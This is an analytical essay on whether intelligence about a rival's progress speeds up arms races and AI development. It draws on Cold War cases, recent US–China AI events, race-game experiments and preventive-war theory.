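The Soviet Union kept racing to develop biological weapons after the United States had dropped out. President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969, and both countries signed a convention banning them in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom believed that the Americans were cheating too. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said they put performance before safety partly because of the danger that the United States would catch up. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

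American deception may have encouraged the Soviet belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that American counterintelligence fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret program.

The convention provided for no inspections, so neither side had an agreed way to prove its innocence. In December 1991 a Soviet delegation finally visited former American weapons sites. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet program, saw no sign that the Americans were still making biological weapons and concluded that his superiors had misled him. By his account, others in the group still wrote a report accusing the United States. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the Russian program in 1992, but the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime, so the visit can't be given much of the credit.

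It is also hard to know how sincere the belief was. Program managers needed an American threat to justify their budgets, but a government that is breaking a treaty also has good reason to suspect that others are breaking it. If the belief was mostly an excuse, better monitoring would have changed little.

### Operation RYaN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States might be preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered them to watch for signs of one. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack." Instructions sent to the London office in 1983 included counting the lit windows in government buildings at night and tracking the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid.

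Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that he and his colleagues did not expect an attack. They reported signs of one because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence and asked for more. Officers had reason to keep counting windows, because reporting that nothing was happening made them look lazy.

During a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. In a 1984 estimate, the CIA judged that Soviet leaders did not really expect a war. A 1990 review for the American president took the danger more seriously, and historians still disagree about how serious it was. There is no good evidence that RYaN, the Soviet program that watched for signs of a Western nuclear attack, made the Soviet Union build weapons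 faster. It is relevant mainly because it shows that monitoring can make a rival look more threatening than it is if it collects only signs of danger.

Intelligence about the other side's fears may have had a calming effect. Gordievsky's reports reached Washington through the British, and in January 1984 President Reagan gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. How much the reports influenced him is uncertain.

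### Testing the model against the cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with four historical cases, sorted by the size of the gap between leader and follower and by whether capabilities were private or public. They rate the risk the follower took in each case as "low" or "high".

| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Low (South Africa's nuclear program) | High (ICBM race) |
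| Public | High (space race) | Low (countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

The model fits past arms races best when the two sides are close and know it. The first Soviet atomic bomb and Sputnik both showed the United States that its rival was close, and the United States sped up its own work each time.

The ICBM race fits the model less well. The United States thought it was behind but was actually ahead, so the "large gap" existed only in American estimates. States in the model also know the correct odds, whereas the Air Force's estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 50 times the true number. The risk also differed from the one in the model, because the United States responded mainly by building more missiles, not by taking less care with each one.

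Soviet behavior after 1961 is harder to reconcile with the model. The gap was then large and public, so under the model the Soviet Union should have eased off, but it began one of the largest missile buildups in history. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for exceptions when enmity is high, which is how they explain North Korea's nuclear program. If the Soviet Union was another exception, the reassuring part of the table may not apply to the rivalries that matter most.

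The race with Germany for the atomic bomb doesn't fit the table either. The table predicts little risk when information is private and the gap seems small, as it did to the Americans. But the United States began a crash program and went ahead with its first test despite the fear of igniting the atmosphere. Germany, which was actually behind, took few risks because it thought a bomb was out of reach.

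South Africa is a doubtful example of a country close behind its rivals, because it built only six bombs and Emery-Xu and colleagues name the two superpowers as those rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues say South Africa chose secrecy over speed because it feared isolation or retaliation. That is a good explanation, but it would also apply to a country far behind. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil may have stayed out of the nuclear race because they could see they would lose, which would fit the model. But they may also have stayed out because the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them civilian nuclear technology and building a bomb would have exposed them to international retaliation.

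Overall, the cases support the claim that states may hurry when they can see that a rival is close. They give much less support to the claim that seeing a large gap calms the state that is behind. In most of the cases, a state's beliefs about the gap, right or wrong, explain its behavior better than the actual gap does.

### Other explanations for the hurry

People who gain from a race have often helped describe the rival. The US Air Force, which stood to get most of the new missiles, made the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. Rendall and colleagues liken the technology industry's warnings about China to past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats in their own interest.

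Elections gave politicians a similar motive. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that playing up Sputnik suited the Democrats who hoped to be president in 1960, and that Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend in missile numbers. Day rejects the popular story that the government kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office. If he knew that the evidence was weak and used the gap anyway, more accurate intelligence would not necessarily have stopped him. But Licklider's (1970) *The Missile Gap Controversy* traces the gap to intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union might have more ICBMs than the United States in the early 1960s, and firmer estimates would have given campaigners less basis for claiming one.

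Nobody can observe how the same races would have gone without monitoring. If the United States had never flown a spy plane or satellite over the Soviet Union, the Air Force's figure of 700 launchers might have gone unchallenged for years, and the Minuteman force might have been much larger. Some evidence supports this. From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the pictures showed far fewer long-range bombers than the Air Force had feared. Eisenhower saw the pictures and resisted demands for much faster spending on weapons.

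The cases are also few and unrepresentative. Most come from one rivalry, and historians remember several of them because someone made a spectacular mistake. Statistical studies cover many more races, but they test whether races lead to war, not whether intelligence makes states careless. Even on that question, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the results as mixed. A 1997 study found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that races in nuclear weapons or between bitter rivals were not.

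### Why good news has less effect than bad news

Some of the difference is logical, because it is easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival has a secret weapons program. One confirmed sighting settles the question. If a search that would find such a program half the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to one in three. If a search that would find it nine times out of ten finds nothing, the chance is still 9 percent. Groves could reasonably have thought that a 9 percent chance of a German atomic bomb was too high to ignore.

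Reassuring intelligence also goes out of date. A photograph of an empty field shows that no missile is there today, but a state deciding how many weapons to build has to plan for the next five or ten years. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States had built more missiles than it needed because it could not be sure what the Soviet Union was planning. The Soviet buildup was well under way by then, so his earlier caution had some justification.

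Countries tend to receive alarming intelligence about a rival before their own program has grown large, but they often don't learn that the rival is behind until their factories are running. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4 percent of American national income. Stopping when Samuel Goudsmit reported that Germany had no bomb would have recovered little of that money and given up a weapon that was almost ready.

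Governments also find it easier to share evidence that a rival is ahead than evidence that it is behind. Sputnik was public knowledge, but the evidence that the Soviet Union was behind came from spy planes and satellites that Washington wanted to keep secret. Eisenhower could not publish the U-2 photographs to answer his critics without admitting to the flights.

The historical record probably understates the effect of reassuring intelligence, because when it slows or prevents an arms race, historians have less to write about. The U-2 photographs seem to have had this effect because they reached a president who was already reluctant to spend more and had not yet committed to a larger program. Reassuring intelligence also has more effect when the rival promises restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop adding ICBM launchers only in 1972, when each could count the other's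 from space.

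## Whether news of a rival's progress has changed the speed of AI development

News of a rival's progress has changed what governments say about AI, and sometimes what they do about it. Cases where such news made AI advance faster are much harder to find. There have been five good candidates since 2016, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which many experts had expected humans to stay ahead of computers for another decade. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese government could learn about AlphaGo without spying, because millions of Chinese people watched the first match and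 DeepMind described its methods in a scientific journal. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's China office, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

But Chinese officials had already named AI as a priority in July 2015, eight months before the first match. Chinese companies were also investing heavily by then, because the techniques behind AlphaGo were producing commercial results worldwide. The Obama White House published its own AI strategy in October 2016. AlphaGo probably made AI more important to Chinese leaders and may have brought the plan forward, though outsiders can't say by how much.

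The plan's targets were also modest for a country in a race. The journalist Garrison Lovely notes in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, only a little above an ordinary market forecast for China made years later. No Chinese company had a comparable chatbot ready when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which would be surprising if AlphaGo had set off a crash program five years earlier.

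### The American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The US government's concerns were mainly military. Officials said China was using such chips to design weapons, and researchers at Georgetown University had found in public purchase records that most of the AI chips the Chinese military was buying were designed by American companies. The ban came seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so alarm about Chinese chatbots can't explain it.

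In the race models, a competitor that learns its rival is close speeds up or cuts back on safety. The US government instead tried to slow China down. Three weeks before it acted, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible.

It is unclear whether the controls slowed China overall. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, that it could still sell there, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of them. The US banned the H800 too in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to chips and had never been money, so the controls were holding it back to some extent. But Chan credits American restrictions with speeding up China's program to make its own chips, which could eventually reduce American influence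 over Chinese AI.

Beijing also learned from the controls that Washington wanted to hold back China's AI and would accept lost sales to do so. If that raised enmity between the two countries, the controls could have made their competition riskier even while slowing China down.

### The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, described the purpose as building AGI before China could win the race. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

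Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence that China is racing to build AGI and found none. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a few times, always in the parts recommending that the United States race to build it. It also contains basic mistakes, such as several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Lovely argues that commissioners with solid evidence would presumably have included it, though he doesn't claim to know that China is not racing. Secret intelligence could in principle provide the missing evidence, but Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

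The belief about a rival in this case therefore had little visible monitoring behind it. Better information might have weakened the proposal, but only if the commissioners were open to it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, pointed to DeepSeek's sudden gains in May 2025 as a lesson that China was doing better than Americans thought. He also said, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should always assume so. Monitoring could alarm someone who follows this rule, by revealing a strong Chinese model, but it could never reassure them, because they would take a weak model as a sign that China was hiding a better one.

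The proposal had more effect on rhetoric than on spending. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, when neither Congress nor the administration planned much AI regulation. But Congress did not create the program in the year that followed. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an order in which he compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

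In 2025, companies were already spending more than a second Manhattan Project would have. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American national income in 1944, and the same share in 2025 would have been about $120 billion. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent over $400 billion on capital projects that year, much of it on data centers for AI.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best released model for mathematics and coding. Anyone could download R1 and test its abilities. DeepSeek also said that the final training run of R1's base model had cost less than $6 million, a figure that excludes research, failed attempts and buying the chips. If knowing that a rival is close makes competitors speed up, American labs should have sped up in the following weeks.

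Several decisions that look like responses to R1 came too early to be responses to the alarm it caused.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its financial year |
| 17 January | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says outside safety testers have finished with a model called o3-mini, and that it will ship in a couple of weeks |
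| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; President Trump, on his first day in office, revokes his predecessor's order on AI safety |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers |
| 24 January | Meta says it will spend $60–65 billion on capital projects in 2025 |
| 27 January | Technology shares fall, and Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in value |
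| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini |
| 4–6 February | Alphabet plans capital spending of about $75 billion for the year, and Amazon about $100 billion |

The best evidence of a change in timing is Altman's statement during the selloff that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." He may have meant it, but OpenAI released o3-mini exactly two weeks after he had promised it in a couple of weeks, and its safety testing had ended before R1 was publicly released.

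Investors at first expected DeepSeek's R1 to reduce spending on AI. AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) explains that shares fell because DeepSeek's low costs made the huge American investments look unnecessary. News that a rival is close can therefore encourage either more spending or less if the rival got there cheaply. The American companies answered that cheaper AI would be used more, and kept building.

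The evidence on safety testing is more worrying but harder to connect to China. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, but the competitors it named, Google, Meta and xAI, were all American. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. That month OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI's safeguards could therefore depend on what it knows about a rival's. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, which requires good information about the rival.

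American policy responded to R1. Trump called it a wake-up call, several agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, and in April Washington restricted another Nvidia chip designed for China, though it relented in July. DeepSeek also gave companies an ordinary commercial reason to respond. A RAND study of website traffic, cited by AsiaOne, found that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after R1's release. OpenAI would presumably have reacted to losing customers to a competitor from any country.

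DeepSeek also published how it had trained R1 to reason. Other developers could copy the method, so even a clear acceleration after January 2025 would not show that news of DeepSeek's progress had caused it.

### GLM-5.2

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The Indian Express' *What is GLM-5.2, China’s latest open-weight AI model* quotes Guillermo Rauch, who runs the developer cloud platform Vercel, as "almost shocked" at how good it was at coding. On 22 June Z.ai's shares rose as much as 42 percent, which took its value above $128 billion. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable 5 in early 2027, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long." With its shares soaring, Z.ai had reason to make that claim whether or not it was true.

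The release coincided with an unusual American slowdown. According to Hindustan Times' *Chips, theft and a shutdown*, the US government had ordered Anthropic in early June to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos, its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't easily check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, then cited GLM-5.2 as a reason to stop slowing American companies down. Within days the government eased the curbs, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

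These events fit the argument that monitoring is dangerous because a state may drop a precaution when it learns that its rival is close. But none of the reports says that GLM-5.2 was the reason. The administration had attributed the order to a "jailbreak", a way of tricking Fable 5 into giving dangerous information, and may have decided that the problem was under control. Some observers thought the shutdown had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military use of the company's AI. Axios also reported on 23 June that officials were still debating how to release the two models, so a decision was coming anyway.

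Experts told AsiaOne that the curbs on Anthropic and a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had in turn increased demand for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, because developers no longer felt safe relying on American services. The shutdown also made China look closer than it was. Sacks said the Chinese model was as good as the "currently available" American ones, but the best American models weren't available then. Earlier in June he had put the American lead at six to nine months. CAISI's tests later found a gap of about six months, but the results came out in July, after Washington had acted.

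### Rhetoric, policy and measured speed

Talk of a race can weaken regulation, which could make AI more dangerous even if development doesn't speed up. The AI Now Institute argues that competition with China has grown from an occasional talking point into a settled position that affects antitrust and data privacy rules as well as government support for industry. But news about China is only one source of this rhetoric, and companies that oppose regulation have used it in years without such news.

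Epoch AI found that progress on its Capabilities Index accelerated in about April 2024, nine months before R1's release in January 2025. The best score had been rising by about 8 points a year, and then rose by about 15. Epoch AI connected the change with the rise of models that reason at length before answering, and with more training by trial and error. If R1 had made American labs much faster, their progress should have picked up after its release.

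Epoch AI's analysis looked for a single change of pace, so it doesn't exclude another, smaller change in 2025. A modest effect probably wouldn't show up in the index. If R1 had made the labs 20 percent faster, the best score would have been only 3 points higher after a year, while the plausible range for a single model, Kimi K2.6, was 11 points wide. A second doubling of the pace would have been much easier to see, and there is no sign of one. A few months of data are too little to judge whether GLM-5.2 had an effect.

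Capital spending grew faster in 2025 than in 2024. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent roughly $150 billion in 2023, $230 billion in 2024 and over $400 billion in 2025, so growth rose from about 50 percent to over 70 percent. But the plans they had announced by early February, just after the shock of R1, totaled only about $320 billion, which would have been growth of about 40 percent. They added the rest later in the year, and mostly attributed the increases to customers' demand for computing power. The timing suggests that R1 did not cause the companies to sharply raise their spending or, as investors had feared, to cut back.

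### Races in which players see everything

An experiment can remove some of these other explanations. In the race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. The unsafe step also earned more points immediately. Against a rival who played safe, it earned 2.4 points, while the safe step earned 1. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a one in five chance of ending. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but could then lose everything, with a probability that depended on how often that player had chosen the unsafe step. The loser kept the points from each round and faced no such risk.

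The two main predictions failed, and the clearest result came from an unplanned analysis of how players reacted to their rivals. When only the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe step next were almost twice as high as when both had played safe.

The reaction to a rival's choice was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent reaction may therefore come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

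Every player could see their rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, so the experiment did not test the effect of monitoring. The paper still recommends monitoring and transparency as ways to stop unsafe behavior from spreading.

Its accompanying model does suggest why visibility might encourage either safe or unsafe play. The model compares four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. Starting safe and then copying does best when the maximum risk is 90 percent, starting unsafe and then copying does best at 60 percent, and always being unsafe does best at 10 percent. A player who can't see the rival's moves can't copy them, so hiding moves would prevent careful players from rewarding care as well as preventing reckless ones from provoking each other.

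Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

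Small changes in the instructions altered these patterns. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as keen on risk, the effect of falling behind reversed, with figures of 50 percent when last and 63 percent when leading. It's also doubtful that language models always understand the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The study is therefore poor evidence about how governments or companies behave. Players also always saw their rivals' past moves, so the study is no better evidence about the effect of monitoring than the human experiment is.

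### Contests that hide the rival's score

Economists have run experiments outside AI that vary what competitors know about each other. In *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020), students competed in 44 contests to make the most accurate predictions from data. A random half of the contests had a public leaderboard that showed every team's score as it came in. Those contests attracted more entries and produced higher top scores.

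Lemus and Marshall estimated the size of the effect in larger contests by fitting a model to 57 contests with cash prizes. In the model, a leaderboard increases the number of entries by 21 percent and the top score by 1.7 percent. Most of the extra entries come from strong competitors. The effect is larger in contests where the lead changes often. If AI development works the same way, American labs should be pushed harder by seeing each other's scores than by news from China, because they often overtake one another.

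Leaderboards can also discourage people. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, studied contests in which players pay for each attempt at a better innovation and the best one wins. Suppose the prize is 100, an attempt costs 10, and only one round is left. A follower who can see the leader's score will try again if an attempt has more than a 10 percent chance of beating it. The leader will try again only if that chance is above about 45 percent. Followers therefore keep trying after leaders stop, but they stop too once the leading score is high enough.

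In short contests with a fixed end date, this discouragement can outweigh the encouragement, and a leaderboard then reduces total effort and the expected quality of the winning entry. The laboratory results largely supported the theory. In longer contests, a leaderboard is better in theory. Nobody has set an end date for the AI race, so longer contests are the better comparison. But a government that believes the race will be decided within a year or two might give up, or turn to other methods, if it saw that it was far behind.

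Hudja and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Deck and Kimbrough in which hiding information led to better results. Players didn't know whether the innovation was possible, so seeing that nobody had succeeded made them pessimistic. A government that saw its rival repeatedly fail to build superintelligence might lose interest in the same way.

These contests provide some evidence that information about rivals can increase effort. They can't show whether such information makes people careless, because the players had no safety precautions to skip and their choices couldn't endanger anyone else.

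### Evidence that would settle the question

An experiment could combine the two designs by having pairs play the AI race game with a disaster that hits both players. Researchers would randomly assign each pair to see nothing about the rival, its position, its choices, or both. Position and choices need separate tests because the formal models suggest that seeing a close rival's position can make a competitor reckless, while seeing its choices can support restraint. The largest difference between risk groups in Fernández Domingos and Han's study was about a third of a standard deviation. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 140 pairs for each of the four conditions, or about 560 pairs in all. Because the players would be volunteers playing for small sums, the results would show how people tend to react but could not establish what a cabinet would do.

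Evidence about real AI development would have to come from labs' internal records. Public release dates aren't enough, because outsiders rarely know what date a lab originally planned or how much testing it dropped to meet the actual one. Labs set release dates and testing schedules in advance, and a surprise such as R1 arrives when some models are nearly ready and others aren't. If a lab's records showed that it regularly shortened planned tests in the weeks after a surprise, but not in other weeks, that would be strong evidence that news of a rival's progress reduces safety. Comparing Chinese surprises with American ones would show whether the rival's nationality matters.

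For governments, the useful records would be the intelligence that officials saw before a decision and the options they had already prepared. Historians obtained such records about the missile gap only decades later, and records about AI may take as long to appear.

Even good records of R1 and GLM-5.2 would cover only fairly small surprises, in which a rival known to be months behind turned out to be a few months closer. In a comment reprinted by Obsolete, the writer Gwern Branwen relays a traveler's impression that China's leaders are content to follow a few years behind the Americans. Branwen expects Beijing to declare an emergency and begin to race if the United States ever demonstrates a working AGI. A weak reaction to chatbots would be little evidence against that prediction.

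## Monitoring as a trigger for sabotage or attack

A government that learns its rival is close to superintelligence may launch a preventive attack instead of trying to outrun it. Karl Mueller lists the forms this could take in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and University of Pennsylvania essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A state could fire missiles at data centers, chip factories or power plants, attack the AI models through computer networks, secretly sabotage equipment, or threaten and even kill researchers.

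The leading state might also attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

### Why promises of restraint fail

A leader could try to calm its rival by promising not to abuse its future strength. But the rival has to believe the promise now, and nobody will be able to make the leader keep it later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

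Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 to either side. Once the state leading in AI has superintelligence, it would win nine times out of ten. War would then be worth 80 to the leader and nothing to the follower, so the leader would never need to concede more than 20. The follower can get 40 by fighting now and at most 20 by waiting, so it fights, even though a lasting even split would have given both sides 50.

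A smaller expected shift in power would give the follower much less reason to fight now. If superintelligence raised the leader's chance of winning only to 60 percent, war would later be worth 50 to the leader and 30 to the follower, and the leader might then concede as much as 50. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war over AGI is particularly plausible if a state can't credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries.

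### Attacks out of ignorance and attacks on schedule

Two theories of preventive war give monitoring almost opposite roles. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) argue that war happens because the stronger state can't reliably see whether a weaker state is arming. If it could see perfectly, the weaker state would know that arming meant being attacked, and would not try. If arming can stay hidden, the weaker state may be tempted to finish a weapon before it is discovered. The stronger state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

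One of their odder findings is that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit states that are not arming. A simplified version of the standoff shows why. Suppose an attack brings the attacker a loss of c and, if the program is real, prevents a loss of b. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance that the program is real is above c/b. If suspects never armed, the stronger state would not attack, and some suspects would start to arm. If they always armed, it would always attack. In equilibrium, they arm with probability c/b, which leaves the stronger state just willing to attack. When b is ten times c, one suspect in ten is arming and nine attacks in ten hit the wrong target. If attacks became twice as effective, so that b was 20 times c, 19 attacks in 20 would hit the wrong target.

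In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that has an imperfect view of another state's nuclear program as it advances. If the two reach no deal, the observer keeps watching and attacks only when the weapon seems imminent. The outcome depends heavily on luck, because the program may succeed before the observer notices, or a mistaken estimate may start a needless war. Bas and Coe find that the progress of nuclear programs, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most real interactions between states seeking a bomb and states that might attack them.

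They also conclude that better monitoring can encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. This is probably because a rival that trusts its monitoring to give warning has less need to attack early, which makes it safer to start a program.

Monitoring can therefore prevent an attack on an innocent suspect, but it can also help a state time a deliberate one. The second effect probably matters more for AI. Washington and Beijing each know that the other has advanced AI companies, so monitoring would mainly help them learn how close the other's program is to superintelligence, rather than whether it exists. A secret government project would be closer to the case Debs and Monteiro describe.

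### False alarms

Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms if the thing it warns of is rare. Suppose a government suspects 1,000 AI programs of being on the verge of superintelligence, and 5 percent of them are. If its warning system flags 90 percent of those 50 programs and 10 percent of the other 950, it raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32 percent of its alarms are true.

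Catching every real program would raise that figure only to 34 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 83 percent. With a second, equally good warning, 81 percent of the programs that set off both would be real, but only if the two warnings were independent. They aren't if two agencies rely on the same informant or share the same assumption. A system like the KGB's Operation RYaN, which collected only signs of danger, would raise far more false alarms than this one.

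The rule from the standoff shows how a government might respond to such warnings. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of a real program is above c/b, where c is the attacker's loss from attacking and b is the loss the attack would prevent. After an alarm, b would have to be more than about three times c. With no warning system, it would have to be more than 20 times c, and if the system exists but raises no alarm, more than 172 times.

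| Loss prevented, as a multiple of the attack's cost | Attacks without monitoring | Attacks with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 140 (95 needless) |
| 30 | 1,000 (950 needless) | 140 (95 needless) |
| 200 | 1,000 (950 needless) | 1,000 (950 needless) |

Monitoring causes 95 needless attacks in the second row and prevents 855 in the third, so its effect on the chance of a needless attack depends on how frightened the government was beforehand. In the last row, the government is so frightened that reassurance has no effect.

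The table assumes that attacks always succeed and that a government must decide immediately. If attacks worked half the time, every threshold would double. A government with more time would also recheck an alarm that is probably false before acting on it. Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that there may not be much time, because AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. The Cold War rivals had years to develop their ideas about deterrence and to get used to talking to each other.

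### China's nuclear program, 1960–64

The United States had several years' warning that China, a bitter rival, was building a nuclear weapon, and decided not to attack. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2001) reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy took the program very seriously. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against it or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

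The case against a strike came largely from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In April 1964 he argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the political and military risks of a strike. Officials could not be sure they had found every facility, and China could rebuild within a few years.

In August 1964 satellite photographs convinced American analysts that a site at Lop Nur, in western China, could be ready for a nuclear test in about two months. But they thought China did not yet have the material for a bomb and would probably not test before the end of the year. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack, and the president approved. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

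In Bas and Coe's model, the observer attacks when a weapon seems imminent, but in this case the United States held back. The error about the date may explain a little of that, though officials had already considered a successful test and decided they could live with it. They held back because they expected the bomb to matter little, since the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China would have a handful. A government that expected a rival's AI to dominate it outright would not have this reason for restraint.

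Uncertainty also discouraged an attack, though Debs and Monteiro's argument might suggest the opposite. They are concerned with doubt about whether a program exists, which makes an innocent suspect look dangerous. Washington knew that China had a program but doubted that it had found all of it, which made an attack look less likely to succeed. The doubt was justified, because American analysts expected China to use plutonium from a site at Baotou, but the bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. A strike on Baotou alone would not have delayed the test.

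### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterward, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and no longer had stockpiles of the other weapons.

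The warnings about Iraq's weapons were much less independent than they looked, because analysts read each piece of evidence in the belief that Iraq was hiding something. Most agencies thought the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about enrichment, correctly thought they were for rockets. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up.

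The analysts believed this because inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear program was much more advanced than American intelligence had thought. They were determined not to miss another program, but trying to catch every real program also produces more false alarms.

Debs and Monteiro use Iraq as their main example. Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, and Saddam Hussein was reluctant to remove all doubt because he wanted Iran to keep fearing him. American leaders expected a quick and fairly cheap war, so they needed less certainty to start one. The case fits Bas and Coe's account less well. Intelligence agencies thought Iraq would need until 2007 to 2009 to make a bomb unless it got fissile material from abroad, so a state that planned to attack only at the last moment would have kept waiting.

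Iraq is a discouraging case for anyone who hopes better monitoring prevents mistaken wars. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. But removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so the weapons estimate may not have determined the decision to invade. The inspectors might have had more influence on a government that was still undecided.

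### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, because everyone would be in danger if the state lost control of its AI, and everyone else would be at its mercy if it kept control. A state that foresaw the sabotage would not make the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

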